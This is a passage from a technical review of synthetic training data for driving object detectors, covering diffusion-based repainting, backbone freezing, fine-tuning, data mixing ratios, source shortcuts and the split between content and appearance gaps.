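2. The diffusion model runs backwards from the simulated video, adding noise step by step, until it reaches a noisy starting point from which it could approximately reconstruct that video.
3. The model removes the noise again, this time with the realistic prompt. Depth, edges and segmentation guide it in both directions.

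The noisy starting point carries information about the original colours and layout, which random noise would not. Wang and colleagues tested the method on CARLA videos. They measured how similar the traffic lights and signs remained to the originals by comparing their features in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The similarity was 0.751, compared with 0.706 for Cosmos-Transfer1. They also used GPT-4o to rate realism, and the two methods scored about equally.

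Their results also show that realism and faithful labels can conflict. At each step, the model makes one estimate of the clean video with the realistic prompt and another with a negative prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = realistic + w × (realistic − negative)

If the two estimates of some value are 12 and 11, w = 3 gives 15 and w = 11 gives 23. The result won 31.9% of comparisons against the standard setting of w = 7 when w was 3, and 57.8% when w was 11, but the similarity of lights and signs fell from 0.762 to 0.713. Adding a blurred copy of the simulated video raised similarity to 0.776 but lowered the share of realism votes to 19.2%, because the blurred copy brought back the rendered style. Wang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their videos are better for training.

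G-buffers are often missing from existing datasets, so some methods use only the finished frame. In *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap*, Pasios (2026) compared two of them: REGEN, an adversarial translator trained to imitate the output of a method that uses G-buffers, and FLUX.2, an image-editing diffusion model. He measured similarity with a distance that agrees well with human judgments of realism, where lower values mean more similar images. The distance between Virtual KITTI 2 and the matching real KITTI frames was 3.73 originally, 2.73 after REGEN, 2.49 after FLUX.2 and 1.78 after FLUX.2 followed by REGEN. REGEN beat FLUX.2 in three other comparisons, and the combination was always best. Pasios explains that diffusion can rebuild crude shapes and materials, while the translator matches the style of a particular real dataset. Like Richter and colleagues, he did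 not train a detector on the results.

### NeuralSRender

In *NeuralSRender*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.2, a video diffusion model, to follow five G-buffers: base colour, depth, normals, metallic and roughness. An encoder compresses each buffer into the same kind of compact grid of numbers that the model uses for video. A small network, the projector, merges these five grids with the noisy video, and the diffusion model removes the noise while following a text prompt.

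In training, the program mixes each number in the compressed video with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × clean + t × noise

The model learns to predict the noise minus the clean value. If the clean value is 10, the noise is 2 and t is 0.5, the mixture is 6 and the right prediction is −8. Subtracting t times the prediction from the mixture gives back the clean value: 6 − 0.5 × (−8) = 10.

Synthetic videos have exact G-buffers but look rendered, while real videos have only the G-buffers that another network estimates from their pixels. Lu and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. They first trained the projector and a small set of added weights on 1,795 clips from a city in Unreal Engine 5, to learn how surfaces relate to G-buffers. They then froze both and trained a second set of added weights on 5,819 real driving clips, so that the model could learn real appearance without learning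 the errors in the estimates. Training on both kinds of clip in a single stage sometimes produced distorted road markings, or a car with its front painted where its rear should be.

On CARLA scenes, NeuralSRender's repainted videos were closer to real driving footage (a distance of 600) than those from the later Cosmos-Transfer 2.5 guided by edges (982). Both methods preserved the scenes' geometry about equally well. However, the real footage came from the same collection as NeuralSRender's training clips, which probably gave NeuralSRender an advantage.

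For the detection test, Lu and colleagues trained YOLOv8 on frames of the same CARLA scenes, either raw or repainted, and tested it on nuImages without any further training. They also trained SegFormer, a segmentation network, and tested it on Cityscapes. The column headed "AP" gives the average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Training frames | AP | AP at IoU 0.5 | Segmentation, mean IoU |
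|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CARLA renders | 16.7 | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| Repainted from depth only | 14.7 | 30.9 | 37.4 |
| Repainted from edges only | 17.1 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| Repainted from base colour only | 18.8 | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| Repainted from all five G-buffers | 19.4 | 40.6 | 40.8 |

### What the comparison shows about artifacts

All five training sets start from the same scenes, so they have the same traffic, camera positions and boxes. The gain of 5.5 points at IoU 0.5 must therefore come from how repainting changed the pixels, so it is good evidence that CARLA's appearance harms a detector on real images.

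An improvement from repainting doesn't show which part of the appearance was responsible, because repainting changes outlines, noise, textures, materials and light all at once. Repainting may also add variety. CARLA reuses a limited library of car models, and a generative model could paint different lamps and grilles on copies of the same car, which would help a detector even if rendering artifacts did no harm. The text prompts can also change the weather and time of day, which would amount to randomization.

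Lu and colleagues did not compare their method with adding simple camera effects to the raw frames, so it is unclear how much the generative model contributes beyond blur and noise. Carlson and colleagues gained 4 to 7 points at the same threshold with their five effects, though with other datasets and an older detector. Lu and colleagues also did not train YOLOv8 on real driving images, so their results don't show how much of the synthetic-to-real gap the repainting closed.

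The frames generated from depth alone were worse for training a detector than the raw renders, even though they came from a video model adapted to real footage. A more photographic style is therefore not enough to improve training. The depth-only videos had nearly twice the geometric error of the full version (0.060 compared with 0.032) and were the least realistic of the repainted sets, with overly smooth surfaces. Either fault could explain the drop in AP.

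The segmentation scores suggest that geometry was the main cause. Segmentation improved from 32.4 to 37.4 with the depth-only frames, whereas it should have fallen too if those frames were simply poor images. Large surfaces such as roads and buildings can still match their labels after loose repainting, but a car that changes shape no longer fits its box. The pattern is milder with repainting from edges. AP rose by 2.3 points at IoU 0.5 but by only 0.4 points averaged over all thresholds, as expected if training on slightly misplaced outlines made the detector's boxes less precise. This reading is tentative because Lu and colleagues report only one score for each training set, and a difference of 0.4 could be chance.

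### Broken labels

The main objection to repainting is that the engine's labels may no longer be exact after the generative model paints over the frame, and exact labels are part of the appeal of rendered images. An error of the same size in pixels lowers IoU more for small objects. If the model paints a car 10 pixels wider than its box, a box 100 pixels wide still has an IoU of 0.91 with the painted car (100/110). For a distant car with a box 20 pixels wide, the IoU drops to 0.67 (20/30), which would count as an error at KITTI's usual threshold for cars.

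How much a fault matters depends on the task. A red light repainted green still fits its box, so it does little harm to a detector that only locates traffic lights, but its label is now wrong for a network that has to recognize the light's color. For a car detector, invented and missing cars are worse. An invented car has no box, so training treats it as background, and a missing car leaves a box around empty road. Lu and colleagues observed spurious objects in the output of Cosmos-Transfer 2.5 when they guided it with edges. They point out that edges extracted from a rendered frame include shadow boundaries, which a model can mistake for objects.

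Pedestrians are difficult to repaint because the same outline can fit many poses. In *BodyBridge*, Azer and Flohr (2026) repainted CARLA pedestrians with Cosmos-Transfer 2.5 and found that many changed pose or turned to face the other way. With depth as the only control, 66.6% of the joints of nearby pedestrians were within half a torso length of their simulated positions. Adding a map that labels the body part at each pixel raised this to 81.2%.

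They then tested whether the pose errors affected a detector. They made nine versions of the same set of about 900 frames, all with the same boxes, added each version to real KITTI training images, and trained YOLO11 six times on each mixture. The version with the most accurate poses made almost no difference to pedestrian detection on KITTI, while less accurate ones lowered AP at IoU 0.5 by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Versions with more accurate poses generally led to higher detection scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

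Azer and Flohr caution that this is an association, and appearance probably also played a part. Under one training recipe, adding real video to the generative model's training data made the pedestrians look more realistic without a clear loss of pose accuracy and roughly halved the harm to the detector. Even the best version did not improve on the real images, whereas Lu and colleagues found a clear benefit from repainting. The findings are compatible because YOLOv8 in the NeuralSRender test had no real driving images to learn from, while YOLO11 already had KITTI.

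### Can better controls and checks protect the labels?

Supporters of repainting can reply that most of these faults come from giving the model too little information. The detection scores support this, since repainting from all five G-buffers did better than repainting from any single input. But even five G-buffers may miss some information, such as the colour of a traffic light, which comes from light that the lamp emits. Richter and colleagues used an emission buffer, but NeuralSRender's five G-buffers do not include one.

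Developers can also check the frames after repainting. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an automatic check that uses segmentation maps to assess generated images. This kind of check can catch a car that has vanished, but it would probably miss a car with its front and rear swapped, because the same pixels still belong to a car.

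Pasios tested his combined method by comparing how networks trained on real photographs performed on the images before and after repainting. A YOLO26 detector scored an mAP of 48.2 on aerial GTA V images, and 49.1 or 47.7 after repainting, depending on the target style. Most vehicles therefore stayed recognisable and close to their labelled boxes. But the detector was far from perfect on the original images, so it could have missed changes to vehicles it had never found.

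### Could a detector learn the generator's traces?

Even with perfect labels, repainting may replace one set of artifacts with another. A detector could learn the generative model's artifacts, such as overly smooth surfaces, instead of the engine's hard outlines. This could be why performance collapsed when Stein and colleagues trained a detector only on Flux edits, although distorted vehicles could also explain it.

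*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports a related failure in a network that steers a car. The network's scores kept improving in a simulator while its driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator warped real recordings to show the road from new positions, and because the warping assumed that the world was flat, it distorted anything standing above the road. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to choose paths that kept the distortions small instead of following the road. The simulator's scores hid the problem because its images had the same distortions as the training images. The first hint was that versions trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator. Testing a detector only on repainted frames could mislead its developer in the same way, although this network was not a detector and its images did not come from a generative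 model.

A model that repaints the whole frame should leave most of its traces on cars and background alike. Because these artifacts would be image-wide, repainted frames would be safer than composites. This argument is weaker when the developer controls objects more tightly than their surroundings, as Cosmos-Transfer1 allows. If the blurred copy of the render guides only the cars, they may keep their rendered look in front of a photographic street, which would tie the artifact to the objects again.

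No published study appears to have trained a detector on repainted driving frames and then tested whether it relies on traces the generative model leaves in the images. The NeuralSRender scores show that any such reliance did not cancel the benefit on nuImages, but it could still have lowered the detector's accuracy. Pose and appearance change together across the nine versions in the BodyBridge experiment, so comparing the versions doesn't isolate the effect of the traces either.

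## The case for real images and real-trained features

Randomization, realistic rendering and repainting all change the synthetic images. A developer can instead leave those images unchanged and use photographs in training too. Photographs have no rendering artifacts, so features learned from them should not depend on any. A detector trained partly on labelled photographs at least has examples of cars without the artifact.

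In freezing, the developer takes a backbone pretrained on photographs, keeps its weights fixed, and trains the rest of the detector on synthetic images. Fine-tuning trains the detector on synthetic images first, then on real ones. Mixing trains it on both together. Freezing is the cheapest of the three because it needs no labelled photographs of the objects the detector has to find.

### Freezing the backbone

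The best results for freezing come from Lepetit and colleagues, who rendered ten household objects, toys and industrial parts onto photographs. They trained Faster R-CNN with two different backbones, InceptionResnet and ResNet101, both pretrained on ImageNet. They tested it on about 1,000 real images from each of two cameras, an Asus and a Point Grey. For comparison, they also trained on about 20,000 real images from each camera. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

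| Training | InceptionResnet, Asus | InceptionResnet, Point Grey | ResNet101, Asus | ResNet101, Point Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| Synthetic, whole network trained | 0.000 | 0.537 | 0.000 | 0.410 |
| Synthetic, backbone frozen | 0.948 | 0.971 | 0.385 | 0.966 |
| Unfrozen after 400,000 steps | 0.000 | 0.606 | 0.000 | 0.491 |
| Unfrozen after 900,000 steps | 0.000 | 0.717 | 0.000 | 0.685 |
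| Unfrozen after 1,200,000 steps | 0.114 | 0.936 | 0.016 | 0.912 |

With InceptionResnet, freezing turned a useless detector into one nearly as good as a detector trained on real images, but its boxes were less precise. At a threshold of 0.75, it scored 0.733 on the Asus images, compared with 0.872 for the detector trained on real images. With ResNet101, freezing still left a large gap on the Asus images, so the method isn't reliable even in this setup.

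Lepetit and colleagues argue that a frozen backbone gives a rendered object nearly the same features as a photograph of it. To check this, they made 1,000 pairs of images, each containing a photograph of a real object and a copy with a rendering drawn over the object in the same pose. The Euclidean distances between the features of the paired images were much closer to zero with the frozen backbone than with one trained further on synthetic images.

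This is weaker evidence than the detection scores, because a raw distance depends on the scale of the features. If further training doubled every feature value, all the distances would double too, but the network would still tell objects apart just as well. A better measure would compare each distance with the distance between two different objects.

The researchers also tested whether the backbone needs protection only early in training, while the rest of the detector is still adjusting. They froze it at first, then unfroze it and kept training on synthetic images. The score fell every time, though on the Point Grey images it fell less when they unfroze the backbone later. By then the detector probably classified most rendered objects correctly, so each image produced only small corrections to the backbone. On the Asus images, the score collapsed even when the backbone had stayed frozen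 for 1.2 million steps. Pretraining on photographs is therefore not enough if later training can overwrite what the backbone learned.

### Why freezing made car detection worse

Tremblay and colleagues tried freezing with their randomized car images and got the opposite result. On KITTI, AP fell from 78.1 to 66.4 with Faster R-CNN and from 71.5 to 69.4 with R-FCN. The Faster R-CNN comparison used the same type of backbone, ImageNet pretraining and IoU threshold as the earlier one, so the choice of detector probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

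Tremblay and colleagues suspect that the variety of their images made the difference. If every car has a random picture on it and stands in random light, few artifacts reliably predict the label, and the backbone can adapt to cars without learning many false cues. In the earlier study, the objects always had their own textures, and the light varied only slightly. *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022) reports a similar result with fully randomized images and a backbone pretrained on COCO. Training every layer worked best, and training only the detection heads was worst, by at least five AP points. Neither study reports the same comparison with less varied images, which is needed to test this explanation.

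The backgrounds may matter as much as the objects. Lepetit and colleagues used background photographs from the same camera as the test images, so every rendered object differed from its surroundings in a similar way. Tremblay and colleagues used Flickr photographs, which come from many cameras, so the mismatch between car and background varied. A consistent mismatch could also explain why training the whole network hurt performance so much more with the Asus camera, if its images differ more from a clean rendering. When Lepetit and colleagues replaced the Asus backgrounds with Point Grey ones, keeping the backbone frozen, the results on Asus images seemed to improve. They attribute this to the Point Grey backgrounds being more cluttered and varied.

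The tasks differ too. Lepetit and colleagues had exact 3D models of the objects in their test images, which a car detector lacks. ImageNet features are learned by classifying objects in photographs and may need more adjustment for traffic. If so, freezing them would also hurt a detector trained on real driving images, but neither study reports that control.

Another explanation is that Tremblay and colleagues used the real test images to decide when to stop training. If the backbone had begun to learn artifacts later in training, this procedure would have hidden the damage.

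A developer whose renderings all look alike therefore has good reason to try freezing the backbone, but letting it train is probably better if the images are heavily randomized.

### Comparing the layers of two detectors

*Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (2023) investigates which parts of a detector's network synthetic training affects. The researchers trained YOLOv3 on either GTA V frames or BDD100K photographs, starting from an ImageNet-pretrained backbone in both cases. They also trained a version on GTA V with the backbone frozen.

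They compared the networks layer by layer with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers represent the same images in similar ways. In its common linear form, it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two layers' outputs, with one row per image and each column's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. If Y is 2X, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 4‖XᵀX‖², so CKA is 1. Unlike Euclidean distance, CKA is unaffected by differences of scale.

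The early layers of the detectors trained on synthetic and real images were similar, and the detection head, which turns features into boxes, differed most. The detector trained on GTA V scored an mAP of about 0.12 on real images whether or not its backbone was frozen, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on BDD100K. Changes to the backbone therefore don't seem to explain the low score. In these game frames, cars and streets share most artifacts, so learning them may have helped detection less than when the objects were rendered onto photographs.

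The similarity of the early layers is weak evidence about how they respond to fine artifacts, though. The detectors trained on 416 × 416 pixel images, but to save memory the researchers shrank the images to 32 × 32 for the comparison, so each remaining pixel covers a 13 × 13 block. If the resizing averages each block, independent noise falls to a thirteenth of its strength, and a hard outline looks much like a soft one. Layers that responded differently to grain or outlines could still have looked alike in this test.

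Differences in content also contribute to the gap between 0.12 and 0.43, because the better detector was trained and tested on BDD100K.

### Fine-tuning on real images

After training Faster R-CNN on randomized cars, Tremblay and colleagues continued training it on real KITTI images. They let every layer change but cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, to a tenth. With all 6,000 real training images, AP reached 98.5, which they report as 2.1% better than training on real images alone. The gap to a perfect score therefore fell from about 3.6 points to 1.5. The test counted only easy cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which left little room to improve, so the gain could be larger or smaller on distant and hidden cars.

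Detectors pretrained on randomized images also performed 1.6% better after fine-tuning on real images than those pretrained on Virtual KITTI, and their advantage grew with the number of real images. The researchers think this is because Virtual KITTI's main strength is its resemblance to KITTI, which matters less once the detector has trained on KITTI itself. Synthetic images seem to be more useful when they contain something the real training set lacks.

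Using just any real images is not enough. A detector trained only on COCO photographs, which include labelled cars, scored 56.1 on KITTI, far below the detector trained on randomized cars and no KITTI images.

The two-cue example shows why fine-tuning on labelled photographs can correct a shortcut. The detector gives a typical real car a probability of 8%, an error of 0.92, so each labelled photograph of such a car produces a large correction that reduces the detector's reliance on the outline. Training on rendered images did little to reduce it.

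*Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* reports that fine-tuning on real images worked better than adding them to the synthetic set. According to the layer-similarity study, *How much real data do we actually need* (2019) came to the same conclusion for driving scenes, using 10%, 5% or 2.5% of the real images. But mixing could also work well there, and a detector trained on one mixed set with only 10% of the real images was better at detecting people than one trained on the full real set.

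### How much synthetic data to mix in

Özeren and Bhowmick (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Tasks*, found that adding synthetic images to real driving images improved camera detectors, and that adding more improved them further. They trained YOLOv7 from random weights to detect cars and pedestrians, using 6,000 KITTI images plus 0, 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 synthetic ones. The mAP on KITTI at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose with each addition, so the best ratio was one to one, the highest they tried. Training on equal numbers of BDD100K and synthetic images also gave better results on BDD100K than training on the real images alone. Training only on synthetic images gave poor results on KITTI.

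Adding the synthetic images to either KITTI or BDD100K also improved detectors' results on the other dataset, which they hadn't trained on. Some of the benefit may have come from longer training, because every detector went through its training set 50 times and the mixed sets were up to twice as large. The researchers, who work for the company that made the synthetic data, say that all the detectors had converged by then, so longer training is less likely to be the main cause.

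A LiDAR version of the experiment used 4,000 real scans and up to 4,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic data lowered scores when the test scans came from the same dataset as the real training scans. Synthetic data can evidently do harm even without the artifacts that matter in camera images. But adding synthetic scans to A2D2, a German driving dataset, improved results on KITTI.

Benkedadra, Saoudi and colleagues (2025), in *From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, replaced real images instead of adding to them. They trained YOLOv11 on 3,000 images of construction sites and tested it on 300 real ones. In some mixtures, the synthetic images were Unity renderings. In others, they came from a diffusion model that repainted real training images while following their edges. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

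| Share of real images | Rest rendered in Unity | Rest made by diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 90% | 62.7 | 57.9 |
| 75% | 40.8 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 33.5 | 49.4 |
| 25% | 19.9 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 19.9 | 45.7 |
| 0% | 4.5 | 38.5 |

Benkedadra and colleagues conclude that a little synthetic data makes a detector more robust, but that too much makes it overfit to synthetic regularities, such as unrealistically sharp edges. They did not test the overfitting explanation. A larger share of synthetic images also leaves fewer real ones, so even harmless synthetic images could lower the score if the detector learned less from them than from the photographs they replaced.

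The exact ratios in the table are not very reliable. Replacing 450 photographs to go from 90% to 75% real images lowered the score by 22 points, but replacing another 450 to go from 25% to 10% had no effect. Each mixture has only one reported score, so chance could explain part of this pattern. The difference between the two kinds of synthetic image is more convincing because it appears at every ratio from 75% real downwards. However, that difference may not be due to appearance alone, since the diffusion images also kept the layouts of real photographs.

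Other studies found different ratios. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) combined photographs from Henan province with Unreal Engine scenes and got the best results with one synthetic image for every two real ones. In *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training* (2022), Burdorf, Plum and Hasenklever favour mixtures with only 5% to 20% real images. They fitted a power law relating accuracy to the number of training images, and estimated that such mixtures reduce the need for real images by up to 70%.

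Studies disagree partly because they hold different things constant. Suppose a detector trained on 3,000 real and 27,000 synthetic images is as accurate as one trained on 10,000 real images. The mixture uses 70% fewer real images, but the same 10% share of real images might do badly if the total had to stay at 10,000. Adding synthetic images generally seems safer than replacing real ones, and they probably help most when real images are scarce. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) reports the most notable improvement in pallet detection when only 10% of the real training images were available.

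### What mixing does to an artifact

Mixing real and rendered images weakens an artifact's connection with the label but doesn't remove it. In the two-cue example, a hard outline appears on 99% of rendered cars and 10% of real ones, so in an equal mixture it appears on 54.5% of cars, compared with 5.5% of background patches. The lack of a hard outline therefore multiplies the odds of a car by 0.455/0.945 = 0.48. A real car with the right shape and no hard outline gets odds of 9 × 0.48 = 4.3, or a probability of 81%, compared with 90% without the shortcut.

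The same calculation for other mixtures gives:

| Share of real patches in training | Real car, right shape, no hard outline | Real background, wrong shape, hard outline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 92% |
| 10% | 48% | 84% |
| 50% | 81% | 52% |
| 90% | 89% | 19% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% |

Even a few real patches greatly reduce missed cars, but false alarms are more persistent. With an equal mix of real and synthetic patches, the detector still reports hard-edged background as a car at a 50% threshold.

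This calculation assumes that the detector cannot tell rendered patches from real ones. If it can, for example from missing noise, it could use outlines in rendered images and shape in real ones. It would then give the real car 90%, but the rendered images would have taught it little about real cars. Recognising the source can also do direct harm when rendered and real images contain different proportions of the objects.

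### The source shortcut

A detector uses a source shortcut when it predicts the label partly from whether an image is real or synthetic. Suppose a classifier is trained to decide whether small image crops show a car. Its training set has 10,000 real crops, of which 500 show cars, and 5,000 synthetic crops, all of which show cars. The rule "synthetic means car" finds 5,000 of the 5,500 cars (91%) with no false alarms. It classifies 14,500 of the 15,000 crops correctly (97%), but it finds no cars in real images.

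Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, studied a subtler version in which developers add synthetic images to correct a bias. Their example is a set of photographs with landbirds mostly on land and waterbirds mostly on water. The developer generates landbirds on water and waterbirds on land until all four combinations are equally common. The background alone no longer predicts the bird, but it still does when combined with whether the image is real or synthetic. For example, birds on water are usually landbirds in the synthetic images and waterbirds in the real ones.

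They prove that, when real images have this kind of bias, adding synthetic images cannot make the label independent of background and source together, because the real images stay the same and, among them, a water background still predicts a waterbird.

Networks seem to use this shortcut in practice. Qraitem and colleagues trained image classifiers on a mix of real photographs and images generated by Stable Diffusion. The features of real and synthetic images formed separate clusters, which suggests that the network judged them by different cues. Maps of the pixels that influenced the decision sometimes highlighted generation errors, such as a dog's paw with too few toes. These experiments did not involve detectors or rendered images.

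The shortcut applies most directly to detection when developers render or paste objects onto photographs. Every synthetic region then contains an object, as in the example with the crops, so a synthetic look predicts an object. In fully rendered frames, the road and buildings look synthetic too. If the 5,000 synthetic cars came with 95,000 crops of rendered background, 5% of the synthetic crops would show a car, the same share as among the real crops. Knowing whether a crop was synthetic would then not help predict whether it showed a car.

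Rare classes can reintroduce the problem even in fully rendered frames. The Chinese rural study includes electric tricycles and roadside stalls, and Burdorf and colleagues found that synthetic data helped especially when it supplied classes underrepresented in the real data. Suppose all the tricycles in the training set are rendered and nearly all the cars are photographed. The detector can then use the rendered look to classify a vehicle as a tricycle or a car, though not to locate it, and may label real tricycles as cars. Rendering plenty of cars alongside the tricycles would weaken this cue, even though the photographs already contain enough cars to learn from.

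### Separate training stages

Qraitem and colleagues avoid the source shortcut by training the network on synthetic and real images in separate stages. The network first trains on synthetic images in which every combination of class and background is equally common, then fine-tunes on the real images. Because all the images in a stage have the same source, the source cannot help predict the label.

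They compared the methods on pictures of dogs and birds against different backgrounds. The scores below are accuracy on real images for the worst combination of animal and background, averaged over several strengths of bias:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 |
| Synthetic images only | 51.2 |
| Balanced synthetic set added to the real images | 48.9 |
| Synthetic images used to even out the groups | 59.5 |
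| Real images first, then synthetic | 59.6 |
| Synthetic images first, then real | 72.6 |

Both kinds of mixing worked much better than training on real images alone, so the source shortcut did not cancel their benefit. Training in separate stages worked better still, but only when the real images came last. Finishing on synthetic images probably made the network overfit to them, as the researchers suggest. The advantage of ending on real images agrees with the detection studies that found fine-tuning better than mixing, although it could have causes unrelated to shortcuts.

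Training in separate stages doesn't remove artifacts that predict the label within the synthetic images. If a developer renders cars onto photographs, the network can still learn to detect them by their hard outlines in the first stage, and it then has to unlearn this in the second. The second stage can also reintroduce biases from the real images. Qraitem and colleagues address this by combining their method with existing techniques that give rare groups more weight, which improved worst-group accuracy by about three points on average.

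### Penalizing the use of the wrong pixels

A developer who makes a synthetic image usually knows which pixels belong to the object, and can use this information to discourage a network from relying on the others. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, do this by adding a penalty to the training error:

total error = classification error + α × ‖(1 − M) × gradient‖²

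The mask M is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The gradient measures how much the score for the correct class would change if each pixel changed slightly, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the score is 2a + 3b, where a is a pixel on a bird and b is a pixel in the background. The gradient is 2 for a and 3 for b. The penalty applies only to background pixels, so it is 3² = 9 before multiplying by α. Reducing the weight on b from 3 to 1 lowers it to 1.

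Nagano and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background strongly predicts the class. A network trained on the original pictures classified 62.2% of the test images correctly. Adding copies with backgrounds edited by a generative model raised this to 71.4%, and adding the penalty raised it to 80.7%. On two other animal datasets, the penalty improved accuracy by less than one point over edited images alone.

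In a related test, where a network trained only on birds' names had to locate the birds, the improvement came from the mask itself. Training on pictures with rectangles pasted in from other pictures gave an average accuracy of 62.3%. The penalty raised this to 65.1% with the correct mask, but lowered it to 60.5% with a random mask and to 61.1% when applied to the whole image. At the strictest overlap threshold, however, accuracy fell from 28.6% to 23.1% even with the correct mask, which would be a serious drawback for a detector that needs precise boxes.

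Rendered driving scenes would suit the method in one respect, because a renderer can supply an exact mask for every car. The penalty could discourage a detector from using the background side of a seam or other artifacts around the car. But it doesn't affect artifacts on the car itself, such as missing noise or a repeated headlight design. It could also suppress useful context, such as the road beneath a distant car.

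A hard outline is a contrast between the pixels on either side of a car's border. Penalizing the outer pixels would make that contrast harder to use, but a detector also needs it to identify the car's shape and place the box. Nagano and colleagues did not test rendered scenes or detectors trained with boxes, so it is unknown whether the benefit would outweigh this drawback.

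## How much of the synthetic-to-real gap comes from rendering

Adding photographs to the training set improves a detector, but this doesn't prove that rendering artifacts were hurting its performance, because the detector can also learn from the real street layouts, real car designs and human-drawn boxes that come with photographs. Hofmeijer and colleagues call it an open question why even a few real images help so much, and suggest three possible reasons: inaccurate models of the sensor or scene, false cues that exist only in synthetic images, and a mismatch in how the target objects look.

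A sceptic can argue that most of the gap has little to do with rendering. A detector that moves from Sim 10k's invented American city to KITTI's Karlsruhe meets different cars and streets, a different camera position, and annotators with their own habits. It would lose accuracy even if the rendered images looked exactly like real footage. Researchers may also blame appearance too readily because they study it more. *Attribute Descent* (2022), which presents a method for automatically adjusting a graphics engine so that its scenes resemble real ones, says that the appearance gap has been widely studied but the content gap has not.

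### Dividing the gap

Prabhu, Acuna and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE*, give the two gaps exact definitions. They treat a dataset as a probability distribution over images, boxes and classes, which splits into three factors:

P(image, boxes, classes) = P(classes) × P(boxes | classes) × P(image | boxes, classes)

The content gap is the difference between synthetic and real data in the first two factors, which cover how common each class is and the sizes and positions of its boxes. The appearance gap is the difference in the third factor.

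Suppose 60% of real cars but 20% of rendered cars are less than 50 pixels high. This is a content difference, and a developer can correct it by giving each small rendered car three times its normal weight in training (0.6/0.2) and each larger car half its normal weight (0.4/0.8). Reweighting doesn't change the images themselves, so it can't add sensor noise that the renderer left out.

The definition still puts more than rendering under "appearance". Prabhu and colleagues include differences in vehicle design, so a game with the wrong car models has an appearance gap even if it renders them perfectly. Researchers also disagree about lighting. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) counts it as appearance, along with texture, colour and reflectance, while *Attribute Descent* counts it as content, along with viewpoint and object placement. Two studies could therefore attribute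 the same performance loss to different gaps.

### Game images against Cityscapes

The best-known result in the sceptic's favour comes from Johnson-Roberson and colleagues. They trained Faster R-CNN separately on three sets of GTA V frames and on Cityscapes, then tested each detector on all 7,481 labelled KITTI images. The scores are AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7:

| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
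|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim 10k | 10,000 | 55.4 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| Sim 50k | 50,000 | 68.6 | 50.1 | 39.3 |
| Sim 200k | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Cityscapes | 2,975 | 62.5 | 42.7 | 35.7 |

A detector trained on 200,000 game frames beat the one trained on real photographs by 5 to 10 points, so the synthetic-to-real gap was negative, although the photographs had an advantage in content. Cityscapes and KITTI both come from Germany and have similar cars and roads.

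However, the comparison is uneven, because the largest game set has 67 times as many images as Cityscapes. The detector trained on 10,000 game frames, still more than three times as many, did worse than the one trained on Cityscapes at every level of difficulty. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues acknowledge that a game frame seems to be less useful for training than a photograph. They attribute this to the game's smaller variety of light, colour and texture, which is mostly a matter of appearance. More frames compensated only up to a point, since going from 50,000 to 200,000 added less than 3 points on moderate and hard cars and nothing on easy ones.

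The game's boxes also followed the rendered pixels closely, while for Cityscapes the researchers drew the smallest rectangle around each car's coarse hand-drawn outline. Suppose a car is 50 pixels wide and 25 high, and its coarse outline gives a box that is 3 pixels short on every side. The IoU is then (44 × 19)/(50 × 25) = 0.67. A detector that learned to draw such boxes would find the car but get no credit at a threshold of 0.7. Some of the game data's lead could therefore come from better labels.

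The game detector's pretrained backbone may also have hidden some of the damage from rendering. The game had about as many cars per frame as KITTI, which the researchers suggest may have helped. The experiment shows that many varied, well-labelled game frames can be more useful than a few photographs, but not that a game frame is as good as a photograph of the same scene.

### Gaps between real datasets

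A detector can also lose a great deal of accuracy between two sets of photographs. Prakash and colleagues, whose structured random scenes did better than other synthetic datasets, also trained Faster R-CNN on real images from BDD100K and from KITTI itself. They tested on 1,500 KITTI images that they had picked at random and kept out of training. The scores are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7:

| Training images | Number | Moderate | Hard |
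|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 70,000 | 54.3 | 45.6 |
| Structured random scenes | 25,000 | 65.8 | 52.5 |
| KITTI | 6,000 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

On hard cars, the detector trained on the synthetic scenes scored 36 points below the one trained on KITTI. The detector trained on BDD100K, whose images contain no rendering artifacts, scored 43 points below it. The 36-point gap alone therefore doesn't show that rendering is the main cause. Prakash and colleagues conclude that there are also large gaps between real datasets.

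This weakens the argument that rendering causes the gap, but it doesn't show that the 43 points come from content. BDD100K also looks different from KITTI because it was filmed with many cameras and includes night scenes. The KITTI score is probably inflated too. With a random split, frames from the same drive could appear in both the training and test images, and a detector might recognise particular streets and parked cars.

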